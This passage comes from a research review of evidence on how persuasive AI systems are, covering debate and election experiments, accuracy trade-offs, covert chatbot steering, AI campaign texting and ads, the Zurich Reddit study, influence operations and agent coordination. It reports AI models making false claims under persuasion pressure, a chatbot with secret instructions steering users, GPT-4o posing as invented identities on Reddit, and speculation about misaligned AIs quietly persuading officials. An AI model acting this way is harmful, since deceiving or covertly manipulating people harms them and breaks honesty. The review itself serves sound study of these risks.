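The researchers found no individual who clearly out-persuaded the AI. They checked because group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders. The most persuasive person's estimated effect was 4.0 percentage points below the AI's. Most people had only 8 to 25 conversations, too few to measure one person's skill precisely, so the researchers' method pulled each estimate towards the group's average. Without this adjustment, a few people appeared to beat the AI, but no more than would be expected by chance.

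### What happened when the AI slowed down

The AI wrote much more than the human debaters, and much faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Over six replies, the AI wrote roughly 1,760 words and a debater wrote roughly 320.

To test whether people could learn to compete, the researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims. But their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 pp.

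The researchers also tested an AI that had to write like a human, waiting about 92 seconds before each reply and keeping its messages close to the debaters' average length. The estimated gap between this AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 pp, with a margin of error of less than 2 pp. People exchanged about as many turns with the slow AI as with the fast one, so the fast one had not won by keeping them talking longer.

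With the same time and space, AI argued about as well as some of the world's best debaters, and it beat them when it could write more. Its lead might be smaller where the setting limits how much anyone can say, such as in a courtroom or on a phone call. It might also be smaller where people can prepare their text in advance. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and prevented persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, to keep out AI-written messages, but a real campaign's staff could paste in paragraphs they had written the week before.

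Even if AI systems only matched world-class debaters, that would matter to anyone with a message to spread, because such debaters are rare and can hold only one conversation at a time, while an AI can hold thousands.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead mainly to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation, whether true or false. This count includes statements like "Rents rose by 8% last year" but excludes value judgments like "everyone deserves a home." The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when it had to write like a human.

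Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in their average effects. The researchers measured it on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims counts equally. Once they allowed for the number of claims, whether the persuader was human made no clear difference. Slowing the AI down lowered its ratings most for the strength of its arguments and for how much people felt they had learned. Its ratings for being enjoyable and understanding fell about half as much.

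Other studies have had similar results. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote four times as many sentences as human persuaders and made more arguments. It also gave practical help, such as the names of vegan brands. The humans were better at asking questions.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. In it, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, and no other instruction worked as well. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their personal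 experience, did worse than telling the model only to be as persuasive as possible.

None of these experiments varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, so something that goes along with claims could explain part of the effect. One comparison also fits the explanation badly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five, yet they were still as persuasive as a slow AI that made about 12. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or persuaded people in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure.

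It is also unclear why extra claims would help. Each one might make the case slightly more persuasive, or a longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a given listener finds convincing. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be closer to manipulation because they would be responding to the length of the list rather than the reasons in it.

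### The accuracy problem

If false claims persuade as well as true ones, a persuader has little reason to check them. In the contests with experts, the total number of claims predicted a persuader's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

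In the *Levers* study, fact-checking by an AI, which the researchers tested against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

- When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions.
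- That version was more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 pp lower.
- In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

These models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from lying. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". In *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped run the study, offers a simpler explanation for the inaccurate claims: a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones.

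Developers may therefore be able to make persuasive models more honest. One training method in the study, which had models imitate successful earlier conversations, raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points without changing how persuasive the models were. A developer who cared only about persuasion would have no reason to use it. Since listeners are bad at spotting false claims, accuracy depends mainly on the people who build and deploy the models.

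### Size, training and personal data

The *Levers* study found that larger models were only modestly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 1.6 percentage points. If the gain were much larger, companies with the most computing power would have an advantage that few others could match.

Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, could matter more than model size. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, but the later one was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive. Judging by the trend in the study, making a model a hundred times larger would add only 3.2 percentage points.

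The researchers also developed their own way to make models more persuasive:

1. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the listener's mind.
2. At each turn, the main model drafted at least 12 replies.
3. The second model picked the one it expected to work best.

Choosing between a model's drafts raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (2025), Hackenburg and Margetts emphasise that very small models can match huge commercial ones this way. The method added much less to commercial models, about 0.6 percentage points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

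These findings weaken the argument that only the owners of the largest models will have persuasive AI. A small group could build a persuasive model without the limits that big developers set. But big developers could still keep an advantage, because the group would need data on which conversations had persuaded people, and the largest gain came from OpenAI's own post-training, whose details are not public.

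Personal information made models only 0.4 pp more persuasive on average. The researchers gave them people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some cases details such as age and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But these results are weak evidence about a trusted adviser or companion, because an assistant could learn much more from years of private conversations than from a few survey answers.

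The two studies differ on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Argyle and her co-authors found no clear benefit from letting people interact with the AI. In the much larger *Levers* study, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model.

### Elections

Most of these experiments asked about policies, on which many people have no firm opinion. Rand and other researchers ran a harder test before the 2024 US presidential election. They had 2,306 Americans talk to an AI that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the AI's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris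 AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris in about six minutes.

The researchers found larger effects in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that opposition voters moved by 10 points or more in many cases. Americans had heard about Trump for years and may never have thought about a law on psychedelics, so the difference between those two results fits the sceptics' view that people are harder to persuade about things that matter to them. Canadians and Poles presumably cared about their elections too, so that view may not fully explain the larger effects.

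Rand told Scientific American that the US result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. That comparison is fair per person, but an advertisement takes half a minute and can reach millions of people who did not ask for it, while these volunteers had agreed to a conversation. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that the volunteers also knew the AI would try to persuade them. The experiments measured their stated preferences, not their votes.

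In all three countries, AI that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than AI that supported left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told every model to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that models' knowledge is uneven in ways that persuasion can exploit. If so, the same model might give one campaign less reliable help than another.

### Getting people to act

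In Gene Sharp's account, power depends on what people do, and someone can change their opinion without acting on it. To measure action, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI ask people in Britain to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). Signing required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

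The second experiment compared eight strategies. Providing facts about the issue was among the best for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. The best strategy for getting signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model combine all the others, including emotional appeals, small commitments and concrete plans for when and how to act.

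Across the eight strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between changes in attitude and changes in behaviour, but a comparison of so few strategies would detect only a very strong correlation. Stronger evidence is that attitudes moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Converting opponents and mobilising supporters therefore seem to be different tasks, and an AI could help a movement become more active without winning over anyone new.

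Unlike the petition experiments, the donation study by the team that ran the contests with experts compared the AI with human persuaders. The team hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and asked them to raise money for the same charity. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what a small donation would achieve. Each volunteer then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

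Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p, a difference of 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, so its advantage may not have come from facts alone.

### Does it matter that the persuader is an AI?

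In Tomaino's studies, people who thought they faced an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, although one might expect people to discount an argument they think a machine wrote. A language model wrote the replies for everyone and only the label changed, so the quality of the arguments cannot explain the difference.

The label matters less in some settings. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* covers an experiment in which AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as AI. Tomaino's participants discussed matters of taste, where people who argue back can easily think of reasons for their own side. The evidence may matter more than who presents it when the dispute is over facts.

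Suspecting an AI of bias does give people some protection against being persuaded by it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct common misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Giving people reason to suspect bias may therefore protect them more than telling them that they are talking to an AI, which may do little. This suspicion would limit the influence of an owner who slanted a popular assistant, but only if users found out about the slant.

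### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the contests with experts for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp. When participants in the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave.

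Two earlier studies measured persistence after only a month. In the *Levers* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, and in the US election experiment, about a third did. If an effect lost 60% of its strength every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but in the contests with experts about 14% remained after five to ten months. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

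The part of the effect that lasted is good evidence that some people really changed their minds, because volunteers who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to repeat it months later. The researchers published a plan in advance for the main experiments but not for this follow-up, though they analysed it in the same way.

A persuader who wants to affect a vote would therefore do best to talk to people shortly before it. Anyone who wants lasting control over what people believe would need to keep talking to them, and it is unclear whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. In the quiz experiment, Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also found that people stayed partly attached to their first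 opinions after hearing repeated arguments from AI.

### From paid chats to everyday use

Nearly all these experiments paid people to have one written conversation with a stranger on a topic the researchers chose. They cannot show whether people would start or finish the conversation without being paid, which matters a great deal in real campaigns. They also leave out voices, faces and existing relationships. A message from a friend or a family doctor may persuade people in a way that neither an AI nor a debater can. Experienced politicians, negotiators and salespeople might also do better than the experts in these experiments. No persuader faced an opponent who could reply in front of the same listener.

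Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday use. They built their own chatbot, similar to ChatGPT, and had American voters use it for four weeks, with incentives to complete weekly tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. For the next eight weeks, they paid 3,160 of these people to have at least ten conversations a week on subjects of their own choosing, and assigned each person at random to one of three groups:

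- One group kept the normal chatbot.
- Another had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The last kept the normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The open conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points when the researchers' five-point scale is converted to 0–100. That is nearly the same as the AI's effect in the contests with experts. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point, which was barely distinguishable from zero.

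Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the secret persuader's conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. This lack of exposure explains only part of the result. After adjusting for users who never saw the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. When the chatbot did raise basic income, it typically wrote only 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

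Timing may explain some of the rest. People gave their opinion immediately after the open conversation, but many had last seen a secret argument days or weeks earlier, so much of its effect could have faded. Among those whose conversations had offered an opening in the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, though this group may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their opinions.

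Users with the secret persuader were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study, though they used it about as much as the other users did during the eight weeks. A company that pushed harder would probably change more minds, but it would also be more likely to lose customers or get caught.

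This is the most direct evidence so far on whether an owner could quietly steer the users of a popular assistant, and it suggests that a single hidden instruction would have a small effect. A one-point shift could still decide a very close vote if it reached everyone. The researchers chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, so they would expect an even smaller effect on a familiar and divisive issue.

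A determined company could do more than the researchers did. It could train the model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, choose which sources it cites, or slant its answers when users bring up politics themselves. Its users might also have relied on the assistant for years. The people in this study had used theirs for a month before the secret persuasion began, and they knew they were taking part in research.

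## Does AI persuasion work outside experiments?

Political campaigns, covert foreign operations and one team of researchers have tried AI persuasion on people who had not volunteered for a study. The campaigns and foreign operations reached few people, and there is little sign that they changed many minds. The researchers, who secretly used AI on Reddit, seem to have been much more persuasive.

### How a large effect becomes a small one

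A persuader's lasting influence on a population is roughly the product of four quantities:

lasting influence = people contacted × share who engage × effect of each conversation × share of the effect that lasts

If any one of these is small, the result is small too. If a campaign's AI texted a million voters and 1.7% of them replied, the rate Tadepalli reports for one campaign in the 2026 US midterms, it would have 17,000 conversations. If each conversation worked as well as those in the contests with experts, it would move the voter by 12.9 percentage points at first, and 1.9 points would remain some months later.

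The initial effect is equivalent to about 2,190 people moving from complete disagreement to complete agreement (17,000 × 0.129), and the lasting effect to about 320 people doing so. Suppose instead that 300,000 of the same million people discuss politics with an AI assistant they already use, and that it argues for one side just as persuasively.

| Who has the conversation | People | Initial effect (full-scale moves) | Lasting effect (full-scale moves) |
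|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who replies to a text | 17,000 | 2,190 | 320 |
| Only the 10% to 20% of them who keep talking | 1,700 to 3,400 | 220 to 440 | 30 to 65 |
| Users of the assistant | 300,000 | 38,700 | 5,700 |

The assistant has almost 18 times the effect of the texts, although its conversations are no more persuasive. The second row is probably more realistic for texting than the first, since a reply like "who is this?" is not a full conversation.

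These figures are not votes, since someone can move from 20 to 33 on the scale and still oppose the policy. Both the 300,000 and the idea that the assistant would argue openly are assumptions. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot with secret instructions moved its users by only about 1 point. Among 300,000 people, that would be equivalent to about 3,000 people moving the full length of the scale by the end of the eight weeks.

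### Chatbots that text voters

Several American campaigns used AI to text voters in 2026. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), a campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. The system can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". He saw it as another way to make people feel his campaign was listening.

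A person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when someone answers, a Republican strategist explains in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*. So a model's skill in argument does nothing to get the first reply. The available figures suggest that few people give one:

| Who sent the texts | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
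| One midterm campaign | Replies from targeted voters | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts, a group active in a Wisconsin court election | Over 10,000 replies from more than 1.1 million people | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, a texting firm | 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts | About 0.8% to 1.2% |

The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio. The group running the chatbot texted people it had identified as undecided, introduced the chatbot as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about a candidate, Chris Taylor. It texted about 110 people for each one who replied.

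Vector Political also told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, which is much higher than its other figure. Both figures could be right if it texts the same people several times or does not count short replies such as "stop" as conversations. Even with a 10% reply rate, the lasting effect in the worked example would be only 1,900 full-scale moves.

It is also unclear how long people stay in these conversations. Tadepalli writes that 10% to 20% of those who replied to the midterm campaign were still engaged after an hour or more. Vector Political gave NPR the same percentages for people who exchanged ten or more texts, which might take only a few minutes. The difference matters because the experiments' effects came from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

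Voters had reasons to ignore the messages, whether a person or an AI wrote them. One woman in Cleveland told NPR she received up to five political texts a day and could not tell who was behind them. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, said campaigns had ruined texting by overusing it, and that AI was "not best used to, like, rescue channels that people already hate". The Spokesman-Review expected the challenge for campaigns to be getting sceptical voters to talk to a chatbot at all.

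All these figures count replies, which are a poor measure of persuasion because supporters and angry opponents may be the most likely to reply. A campaign would need a control group of voters it did not contact to find out whether its chatbot changed minds. Campaigns may be reluctant to share such results. Vector Political said its clients did not want to reveal their methods and were unsure how the public would react.

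The chatbots might help a campaign even if they persuade nobody, because the campaign can learn what a voter wants from each conversation and use that in later messages. Vector Political describes its product as a way of "listening". A campaign could also learn from thousands of these conversations which arguments to use in its speeches and advertisements, which reach far more people than the texts do.

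### AI-made advertisements

Campaigns spent much more on advertisements made with AI in the 2026 US midterms than in the 2024 elections. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, found 33 of these ads in its first count, in May 2026, and at least 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent on them (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*). It put total spending by October at more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 elections, according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. After the election, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put spending at $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

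The real total is probably higher. The researchers looked for news reports, disclaimers and images that seemed artificial, so they would miss a convincing ad without a disclaimer. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* notes that the federal government and many states do not require disclaimers, and that only 48% of the first 33 ads had one. In October, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) cited a report that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer.

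Still, AI-made ads were a small part of the campaign. Total spending on political advertising had reached almost $3 billion by 9 August, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026). The AI-made ads that researchers had found by early September cost less than 3% of that.

Tadepalli reports, citing the fact-checking organisation Poynter, that campaigns acknowledged the ads were not very effective. Many Democrats avoided making them and attacked Republicans for doing so. In Texas, Republican ads made with AI portrayed the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, as a radical who defaced Bibles. He answered with an ad in which he walked past television sets playing the Republican ads and told voters that he didn't need AI because the truth about his opponent was bad enough. Another of his ads carried the label "Made by humans, not AI."

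### What the election result can show

Tadepalli's main evidence that AI persuasion failed in the midterms is that voters did not swing late towards the party that used it most. Republicans paid for most of the AI-made ads, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is good evidence against a very large effect. If AI-made ads had moved the whole electorate by five or ten points in the final weeks, Republicans would probably not have fallen short of their polls. But it is much weaker evidence that the experiments were misleading, because voters cannot question an AI-made ad as they could an AI in conversation. The chatbots do resemble the experiments, but they were used to support both parties. Parsi is a Democrat, and Defend Our Courts had earlier supported "Democratic-aligned" judges in Pennsylvania.

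Final polls would miss only late changes in voters' choices. If an ad persuaded a voter in August, the final polls would already include that change. Polls can also be wrong because pollsters misjudge who will turn out.

Some of the ads may have driven voters away. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) describes growing evidence that such ads can backfire, and cites the criticism Andrew Cuomo received for AI-made ads about Zohran Mamdani in New York's mayoral race. If the ads backfired in the midterms, that would support Tadepalli's view that campaigns gained little, but the reason would be that voters disliked these ads, not that AI is generally unable to persuade.

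An even bigger problem for the test is that the expected effect is too small to detect. In the worked example, the text campaign shifted average opinion among a million voters by 0.22 points at first and 0.03 points in the long run, far less than the four-point polling error. So the chatbots could have been as persuasive as the experiments suggest without having a detectable effect on the results.

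A more informative test would compare candidates of the same party. If Republicans with heavy AI advertising did no better relative to their polls than Republicans with little, the ads probably had no effect. But campaigns do not choose where to advertise at random, so this comparison would still be weaker evidence than withholding the ads from a random group of voters.

### What a persuaded voter costs

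Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods. The estimate comes from the study that compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with campaign videos. At those prices, persuading 10,000 voters would cost $480,000 to $750,000 with AI and $1 million without it. The saving would be useful, particularly in a close race, but a campaign that could not afford $750,000 would still be unable to compete.

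A campaign cannot keep winning voters at the same cost per voter, because it usually reaches the most willing listeners first and then has to spend more on people who ignore it.

The estimate is also a poor guide to what persuasion would cost the owner of a popular assistant, whose users start the conversations themselves.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who were not paid and did not know they were in a study. The researchers had GPT-4o write replies and posted them from anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind.

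According to Linch, the AI did better than about 98% of the Reddit forum's real users. The same model had ranked at about the 78th percentile in an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors compared its written arguments with replies like those on the forum. Linch takes the difference as a sign that ordinary tests may underestimate what models can do. But the two tests measured different things, since the contractors rated arguments and the Reddit users judged whether their own minds had changed.

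The experiment was also unethical. Nobody had agreed to take part, and the AI posed as a rape victim in some replies and as a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse or a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter in others. Some of the people answering these invented characters may have had painful experiences of their own. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash.

Linch thinks the deception makes the result more realistic in one respect, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will also lie. Experiments that follow ethical rules cannot show how well a model persuades when it invents a life story. In the *Levers* study, telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. But false identities are different from false facts, because a reader may discount a statistic from a stranger and still trust someone who claims to have lived through the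 event.

The result doesn't show that AI could do as well elsewhere. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments and were ready to read long replies, so they gave the AI attention that campaign chatbots didn't get. Its competitors included people who had left hasty comments, and beating 98% of them is easier than beating 98% of professional persuaders. A delta is also only a user's own report of a changed view, made soon after reading the reply. Much of that change could have faded within weeks, as it did in other experiments.

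### Covert influence operations

OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on covert operations that used ChatGPT, including ones run from Russia, China and Iran. It rates them on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined the company, devised to measure how far an operation spreads:

1. The posts stay within one community on one platform.
2. They spread to other communities on one platform, or appear on several platforms without spreading on any.
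3. They spread on several platforms.
4. Mainstream news organisations repeat them.
5. Celebrities or other well-known people repeat them.
6. They lead to a change in policy or another concrete response, or to a call for violence.

Tadepalli writes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This crude attempt at synthetic consensus failed to get real users to join in.

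The scale measures spread, which is easier to observe than persuasion. A false story that reached a newspaper could score 4 even if no reader believed it, and a post that convinced everyone in a small group of army officers might score only 1. The scale suits operations aimed at the public, which usually need to spread widely.

The reports also cover only the operations that OpenAI detected. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, and operators who ran a freely available model on their own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records. The first report describes the models and methods of 2024, which were much less capable than the persistent, adaptive swarms that Schroeder and colleagues worry about. It shows that early operators gained little from AI, but it is weak evidence about what a careful operator could do now.

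Tadepalli cites a more recent example, in which the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell its chips to China. He doubts that an anonymous account repeating a slogan ever changed anyone's mind. That is plausible, but hundreds of accounts might still make a position look more popular than it is to a journalist or an official's staff, even if no single post convinces them.

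### How persuasive is AI overall?

In October 2026, Linch tried to combine the experiments with this real-world evidence. Linch describes four rough levels of persuasive ability: the median person, the median professional at their own job (such as a salesperson, marketer or diplomat), the best humans (such as Bill Clinton in personal conversation or Henry Kissinger in diplomacy), and superhuman. Linch's best guess is that AI falls between the median person and the median professional.

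The experiments point to the top of that range or beyond. They may even understate what AI can do, because academic studies often test old models and ethical rules limit the methods researchers can use. But Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible influence than to a few contrived experiments. Linch is only moderately confident in this judgement and says it is "surprisingly difficult to know" how persuasive current systems are.

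The judgement makes sense given how broadly Linch defines persuasion. By this standard, being ignored is partly a failure of persuasion, because a salesperson's job includes finding customers, getting them to listen and building a relationship. A chatbot that argues very well with the 1.7% who reply has done only part of that job.

However, a lack of visible influence can also reflect limits on how people use AI, even if the AI is persuasive. Most campaigns have let AI speak only after a person made the first contact, and some texting firms refuse to let it talk to voters at all. One of them, Scale to Win, told NPR that the risk of a chatbot saying something false or horrific in a candidate's voice outweighed the benefits.

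So Linch may be right about how much AI persuades people today and still underestimate what the same models could do with better access to an audience. The estimate could also become outdated even if the models' arguments don't improve, for example if people start letting AI agents read their messages and make decisions for them.

### Influence that these data would miss

Reply rates, polls and influence reports mostly measure outsiders' attempts to persuade the public, so they would reveal little about an assistant that its own developer had slanted. Its users would already be talking to it, so there would be no reply rate to record. Its effect would probably build up over months, and poll respondents would be using it too, so the polls would already reflect the change and there would be no late surprise. OpenAI's reports cover customers' misuse of its models, not bias in the models themselves.

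Assistants do have a large potential audience. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a Pew survey from June 2026 in which about half of American adults used chatbots and about four in ten used them to search for information. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that one in five adults in Britain, more than 10 million people, said they had used AI to find information about that year's elections. At that rate, the worked example would have 200,000 assistant users instead of 300,000, and a lasting effect equivalent to 3,800 full-scale moves. Many of these users would only have asked about dates or polling stations, so the realistic figure is lower still.

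Some people ask for more than dates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from advancing in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. The advice was tactical and served her own aim, and there is no suggestion that anyone had slanted it. But voters like her treat assistants as nonpartisan researchers, so they might not look for a slant.

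People might not notice simple mistakes in AI answers. According to Anchor Change, the think tank Demos found misinformation in AI services' answers to 34% of its questions about three Scottish constituencies. The answers included invented scandals, wrong election dates and a false claim that voters needed identification. Errors like these can change what people do even if the AI isn't unusually persuasive. For example, a voter without identification may stay at home if she believes she needs it.

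Public data would be even less likely to reveal that an AI had persuaded a few officials. If an AI changed the mind of the one senator whose vote decided a bill, the average opinion of a million people would move by at most a ten-thousandth of a point. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* adds that a second, independent AI might not expose such an attempt, because it might never get the chance to see the lie. In the discussion of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, one reader imagined a likeable but not necessarily very clever AI that got several talented people attached to it and encouraged them.

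These possibilities limit what the data can rule out, but they are not evidence that any of this has happened, and sceptics can fairly ask for cases. A slanted assistant would be easier to find than private influence on an official, because researchers can ask the assistant the same question from both sides and compare its answers, as they already do in audits of political bias. An official's private conversations leave no public record, so investigators would need to see the advice and establish what the official would have decided without it.

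## Do AI agents coordinate better than people?

Teams of AI agents have finished some very large tasks in days, mostly tasks whose results software could check. But two agents often fail together at a job that one could do alone, and large groups of copies can all make the same mistake at once. One study compares agents directly with people, but none of the evidence below compares them with a real human organisation.

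AI agents that work well together on assigned tasks increase the power of whoever assigns the tasks. If agents start helping each other without being asked, their owner will find them harder to control. To gain power for themselves, they would probably also have to pursue a shared aim of their own for a long time.

### What limits human organisations

Communication between people is slow. A group of ten contains 45 possible pairs, and a group of a thousand contains almost half a million, so large organisations can't have everyone consult everyone else. Instead, they pass information up through layers of managers and lose some at each layer. If each of four layers passed on 90% of the important information it received, about 66% would reach the top.

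People also have interests of their own. A salesperson on commission may promise customers things the factory can't make. Managers can watch for this, but their time costs money, and they need supervision too.

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist, rather than everyone buying each other's services, because using a market has costs. A bakery that hired a new driver for every delivery would spend time finding drivers, negotiating and writing contracts. Employing one driver avoids most of this, but the bakery then has to supervise him. Firms stop growing when organising one more task internally would cost more than buying it from outside. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) applies this reasoning to teams of AI agents, asking when the gains from dividing up work exceed the costs.

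The difficulty of supervising human helpers also protects people from concentrated power, because those helpers can refuse orders or leak information. An organisation without this difficulty could be much larger and still obey a few people.

### What identical copies gain and lose

Copies of one model could avoid some of these difficulties. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that an AI system can be copied along with everything in its memory. A company with one agent that understands its accounts could soon have a thousand. Because agents read and write quickly, they could share full records instead of summaries. They also suggest that a future AI chief executive, at least as capable as people at most mental work, might be able to "talk" to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of managers.

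Copies of an AI agent with the same instructions also have no separate salaries or careers to protect, so they may need less supervision to keep them from putting their own interests first. That advantage shrinks when the copies work for people with different goals.

Identical agents also have a disadvantage, because they can all make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the faults in a program. If they miss faults independently, 0.1% will get past all three, but if they are copies that overlook the same faults, 10% will. Genewein and colleagues note that human groups benefit from having members with different specialisms, and consider it an open question how far a group of similar models could benefit in the same way.

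Agents also lose information when they hand work to each other. One agent might record a price as "about £2 million, not yet confirmed", and the next might shorten this to "£2 million". Every later agent would then treat a guess as a fact. Liu tested different ways of organising agents, mainly on 8,000 simulated tasks. Teams that imitated human organisations often did worse than teams with a lasting shared record that every agent could inspect. The simulation shows how handoffs could cause failures, but it is weak evidence of how often they do so in real companies.

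### Large teams on checkable tasks

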